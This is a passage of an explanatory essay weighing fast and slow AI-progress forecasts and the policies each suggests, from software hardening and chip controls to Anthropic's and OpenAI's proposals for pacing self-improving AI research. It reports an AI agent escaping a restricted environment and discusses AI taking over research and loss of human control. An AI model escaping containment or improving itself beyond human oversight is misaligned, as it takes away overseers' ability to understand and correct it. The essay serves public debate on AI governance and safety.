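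The record is even less informative about whether AI will take decades to diffuse. Revenue and the share of work done with AI have both grown faster than most people forecast, which is evidence against a very slow start. But neither measure shows whether hospitals or courts will take five years or thirty to reorganise around AI. The tournament's next group of questions resolves in 2030, which will be too late to help anyone prepare if Lifland and his colleagues are right about 2027. One of those questions is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have agreed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and experts 9%.

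## What does each view recommend?

Governments and AI companies have to choose policies before anyone knows which forecasts are right. People who expect gradual change mostly want society to become better at withstanding harm from AI, while people who expect rapid change also want a way to slow AI development.

### Resilience or nonproliferation?

*Nonproliferation* means keeping the most powerful AI in few hands, as governments have tried to do with nuclear weapons. *Resilience* means building many separate defences that limit harm whoever causes it. In their essay on government intervention for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it depends on one barrier. Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons took decades of diplomacy, inspections and military confrontation, and it was possible because a bomb needs enriched uranium.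 But the methods for building AI are widely known, and rivals can match the best models within months.

Suppose a new model is very good at finding flaws in hospital software. A government could keep it from criminals, but only until they got a similar model, perhaps an "open-weight" one that anyone can download. Software suppliers could instead use the new model to find and fix the flaws first. Those fixes would work whichever model the criminals used, although a better model might find new flaws. Kapoor and Narayanan want investment in this kind of testing for hospitals, schools and power grids, which often can't defend themselves. They accept that restricting a model can help in the short run by giving defenders more time.

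Narayanan and Kapoor also worry about who would control a barrier to AI's spread. A government would need lasting power over what companies and researchers may build and publish. They fear people who use AI for their own ends more than AI acting alone, so they would often rather make powerful AI widely available than concentrate it. They point to encryption software, which the American government once restricted because it feared the software would help criminals. The government opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually ended the restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

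People who hold the fast view reply that resilience built over years will fail if AI's capabilities jump within months. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, estimate that AI's hacking abilities double about every five months. They also support a three-year national effort to fix flaws in widely used software. If the trend continued, those abilities would grow almost 150-fold before the effort ended. Defenders would have better AI too, but a hospital that rarely updates its software would get little help from it.

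Biological attacks may be even harder to defend against. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that an attacker still needs materials, equipment and practical skill, so companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen for suspicious orders. Fist and colleagues also recommend screening, but warn that AI could help attackers more than defenders. AI can supply the knowledge that an attack largely depends on, but defence needs factories and stockpiles that take time to build.

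Restrictions could provide more time than Kapoor and Narayanan expect. Fist and colleagues estimate that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the best American ones. They think the United States could extend its lead over China to more than two years by tightening controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, preventing the theft of models, and stopping Chinese companies from training on American models' answers. That would allow time for a good deal of defensive work, if someone funded it.

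*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) illustrates the problem by imagining the past century's events and technological advances happening ten times as fast, with people thinking no faster. The Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. The paper therefore recommends making some arrangements in advance, such as spreading data centres across democratic countries and keeping the best AI available to many parties. Both sides want to prevent concentrated power, but the fast-timeline side expects to have much less time to do it.

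### What are the proposals for slowing down?

People who expect fast timelines want companies to disclose more about their internal models and give outside evaluators access to them. They also want limits on automated research and preparations for a pause. They recommend these measures because better hospital software would not help outsiders learn what a company's unreleased models can do, or stop those models from taking over research.

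The employees' letter *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) asked the American government in July to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed it initially, and 1,386 have now signed. The signers want the ability to slow down but are not yet asking anyone to do so. They argue that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world lacks the tools to do it together. For example, the United States and China would each need to check that the other was keeping an agreement without seeing its secrets. Fist and colleagues cite an optimistic estimate that barely 50 people worldwide are working on the necessary technology.

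In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress. Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a federal law that would require companies to assess the risks each time they started training a new frontier model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a model's training, internal use or release if it posed an unacceptable risk.

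Amodei's most direct limit on self-improvement is a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a significantly more capable model to improve future ones. He opposes stopping altogether, calling it "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI has great benefits, and that companies can build it safely.

Anthropic has taken some steps on its own. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company postponed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next models from November to January. No incident prompted the delay. Anthropic will use the time to protect the models from theft and improve their alignment. It has also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more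 than 100 people to safety and security work. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on improving later ones.

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's plan, argues for limiting how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026), companies would have to show that their safeguards are adequate before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. OpenAI says it already paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a restricted environment. But its proposal doesn't specify the first limit, who would check compliance, or any penalty for breaking the rules.

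OpenAI suggests measuring capability partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text (lower is better). Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, objects that companies' scores are not comparable, because their models divide text into tokens differently. Suppose two models each have 1.4 units of uncertainty about a word. The one that treats the word as one token scores 1.4 per token, while the one that splits it in two averages 0.7. Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, so its models would look closer to a limit than they are. Measuring uncertainty per character would solve this problem, but regulators would still have to decide what score counts as dangerous.

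### How much time would the proposals gain?

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that Anthropic's six-week training delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Research continues during the delay, so the company can still find better methods. According to the AI Futures Project's median estimates, a rule about how companies use new models would gain more time.

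| Waiting period | Delay before AI matches the best human AI researchers | Delay before AI can do nearly all white-collar work |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days, throughout takeoff | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days, from January 2027 | About 2 months | About 3.5–5 months |

These figures are very uncertain, and the second row generously assumes that companies wait after every small improvement. A law covering only "significantly greater" capabilities might let a company make many small improvements without ever waiting. Still, the estimates suggest that the 14-day experiment, if Anthropic continues it, matters more than the training delay that made headlines.

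In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) finds 14 days absurdly short. He compares Anthropic to someone driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who slows from 90 kilometres an hour to 85. Lifland also thinks Amodei's plan is too weak. He wants to pause AI research as soon as possible and then try hard to negotiate an international slowdown with China. If China refused and kept racing, he would resume development as slowly as possible without falling behind. He expects that making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower progress, far longer than America's lead over China.

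Lifland's plan depends on China seeing a pause as a sign of good faith, but China could instead see it as a chance to catch up. Amodei's plan has a similar problem on a smaller scale, since competitors can keep working during the 90 days a company waits. According to Constantin, the day before Amodei announced Anthropic's delay, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. *OpenAI lays out its progress towards 'recursive self-improvement'* (Kahn, 2026) describes the same tension inside OpenAI. In September, the company said its AI agents were doing three days of work for every day its human researchers did, while its chief scientist hoped for a slowdown.

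Critics also suspect the companies of seeking *regulatory capture*, in which an industry shapes rules to serve itself, for instance by supporting required tests that a small competitor can't afford. Amodei acknowledged in September that Anthropic's support for regulation had drawn this accusation. The suspicion is reasonable, especially since Anthropic had gone public less than two weeks before the November plan came out (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

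Some of the plan doesn't fit that explanation. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that states should be free to pass stricter laws in most areas, and that complying with regulation should not protect companies from lawsuits. A company that only wanted convenient rules would probably ask for the opposite. The rules could still help large companies whatever Amodei intends, so Congress should limit them to frontier developers and keep those developers from choosing their own evaluators.

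### Where do the two sides agree?

In November 2025, three of the people who wrote *AI 2027* joined Narayanan and Kapoor in a statement, Asterisk's *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. It grew out of a workshop whose participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future and were surprised to find none.

The five agreed that nobody has solved alignment, so people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They opposed giving current AI autonomous control of critical systems, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions. They wanted independent audits during and after training, stronger protection for whistleblowers, and more technical expertise in government. They also agreed that AI's spread through the economy is generally good, partly because it can strengthen defences.

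The two sides' most important agreement was that rapid AI improvement in secret would be dangerous, possibly catastrophic, and worth watching for. They agreed on this even though *AI 2027* predicts that automated research will cause an intelligence explosion, while Narayanan and Kapoor expect other bottlenecks, such as a lack of real-world data, to prevent one.

Some of the statement's forecasts look less plausible now. The five expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science on its own, and Lifland's median for AI as capable as top humans at virtually everything was 2035, much later than his current forecasts suggest. The policy recommendations have held up better because they don't depend on a particular date.

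The statement also left a large disagreement about control unresolved. Asterisk reports that the *AI 2027* team expects methods other than alignment to fail as AI becomes more superhuman. Narayanan and Kapoor think those methods will help manage AI's effects. Among its objections to their work, AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* rejects the idea that control can be enough without alignment and opposes setting risks aside because they are speculative or not immediate enough.

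### Should the law keep people in the loop?

In September 2026, Narayanan went further and suggested regulating the fully closed research loop, in which AI improves AI without human involvement. Amodei's waiting period is meant to address the same danger. He calls it "dangerous and ill-advised" for any company to let models build their successors without human intervention and understanding. OpenAI says it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control.

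Such a rule fits the slow view better than restrictions on releasing models do. Kapoor and Narayanan consider a restriction more extreme if it acts before there is evidence of harm, burdens people who are not directly responsible, or bypasses normal government. A ban on releasing a model burdens its developer because of what criminals might do with it, whereas a company that loses control of its own research loop is directly responsible for the result. If Congress passed the rule in the ordinary way, the only remaining objection would be that it acts before there is evidence of harm. But Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2025 that many limits on AI's power would hold even if AI improved itself, so they would probably want a narrow rule.

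The slow view predicted that humans would stay in the loop because research could not run without them. If AI could do the research alone, they would stay only because a law like this required it. Companies can evade a law more easily than a real bottleneck, and they are more tempted to as people add less to the work.

A rule that required only a human signature on each new model would keep people in the process without giving them control. A better rule would require staff to explain why the new model is more capable, know what it was trained to do, and have enough time and authority to stop the next training run. Evaluators inside the company could check this by asking the staff. A waiting period would give staff time to investigate, but the company would still have to use that time well.

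### What should governments do if they can't tell which view is right?

A government that follows the slow view may build its defences too late if the fast view is true. In the worst case, people would lose control to a much more capable AI and could not regain it. If the government follows the fast view and the slow view is true, it delays useful medicines and gains powers it doesn't need. It may keep those powers after the fear has passed. Kapoor and Narayanan say this happened when bombings with dynamite led to wider FBI surveillance. But such mistakes are easier to undo than an AI takeover would be, and governments did end the encryption restrictions.

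The case for slowing down depends on both the chance of an intelligence explosion and whether companies would use the time to make AI safer. Suppose there is a 15% chance of an explosion, and a three-month delay would cut the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point if one happened. The delay then lowers the overall risk by 0.15 percentage points, which is worthwhile if the catastrophe would be at least as bad as losing AI's benefits for about 170 years. Most people would probably think human extinction was worse than that. But if the delay cut the risk by only a tenth as much, the figure would rise to about 1,700 years. This calculation leaves out the danger of giving governments too much power.

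The economics writer Noah Smith gives a reason to worry less about an intelligence explosion itself. On his blog, Noahpinion, he writes as if one has already begun, yet he finds that people still commute, sit at computers and collect their pay, and that productivity growth is decent but unremarkable. If that continues, what people can do with the extra intelligence may matter more than whether AI improves itself.

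Smith's argument is a good reason not to redesign the welfare system in expectation of mass unemployment next year, but it is less reassuring about safety. The acceleration METR found at Anthropic is recent, and the fast view expects the largest economic effects later. AI can also do serious damage before it changes daily life, as the break-in at Hugging Face showed.

Some measures are worth taking on either view because they cost little or prevent harms that are already happening.

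| Measure | If change is gradual | If change is rapid | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixing flaws in hospital and power-grid software | Prevents ordinary cybercrime | Removes easy targets before stronger AI arrives | Money and skilled staff |
| Prompt incident reports and outside evaluators | Companies and regulators learn from failures | Governments can notice a secret acceleration | Possible leaks of company secrets |
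| Research on verifying how data centres use chips | May never be necessary | Makes an international slowdown easier to enforce | Small |
| A 60–90-day wait before new models do AI research | Slows research for limited benefit | Gains about 2–5 months | Slower progress, and lost ground to companies that don't wait |
| Pausing AI research now | Delays AI's benefits for little gain | Could buy time for safety work and negotiation | Very high |

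The first three measures are clearly worthwhile. The waiting period is less clearly so, but it seems reasonable now that AI leads a growing share of research, and Congress could shorten it if evaluators kept finding no problems. An immediate pause makes sense only to someone who thinks the fast view is fairly likely and expects other countries to cooperate.

Governments can also prepare for a slowdown without starting one. Fist and colleagues propose setting thresholds in advance for when automated research becomes too risky. If a company crossed one, it would move researchers and computing power from the riskiest work to safety, defence and spreading existing AI. Companies would give up little if the slow view is right, since they might never reach the thresholds. However, outsiders would have to measure progress, because a company's public statements may not reveal how close it is to a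 threshold. Anthropic said in August that it was still below its own threshold for faster research, but by late November it had said that it met that threshold.
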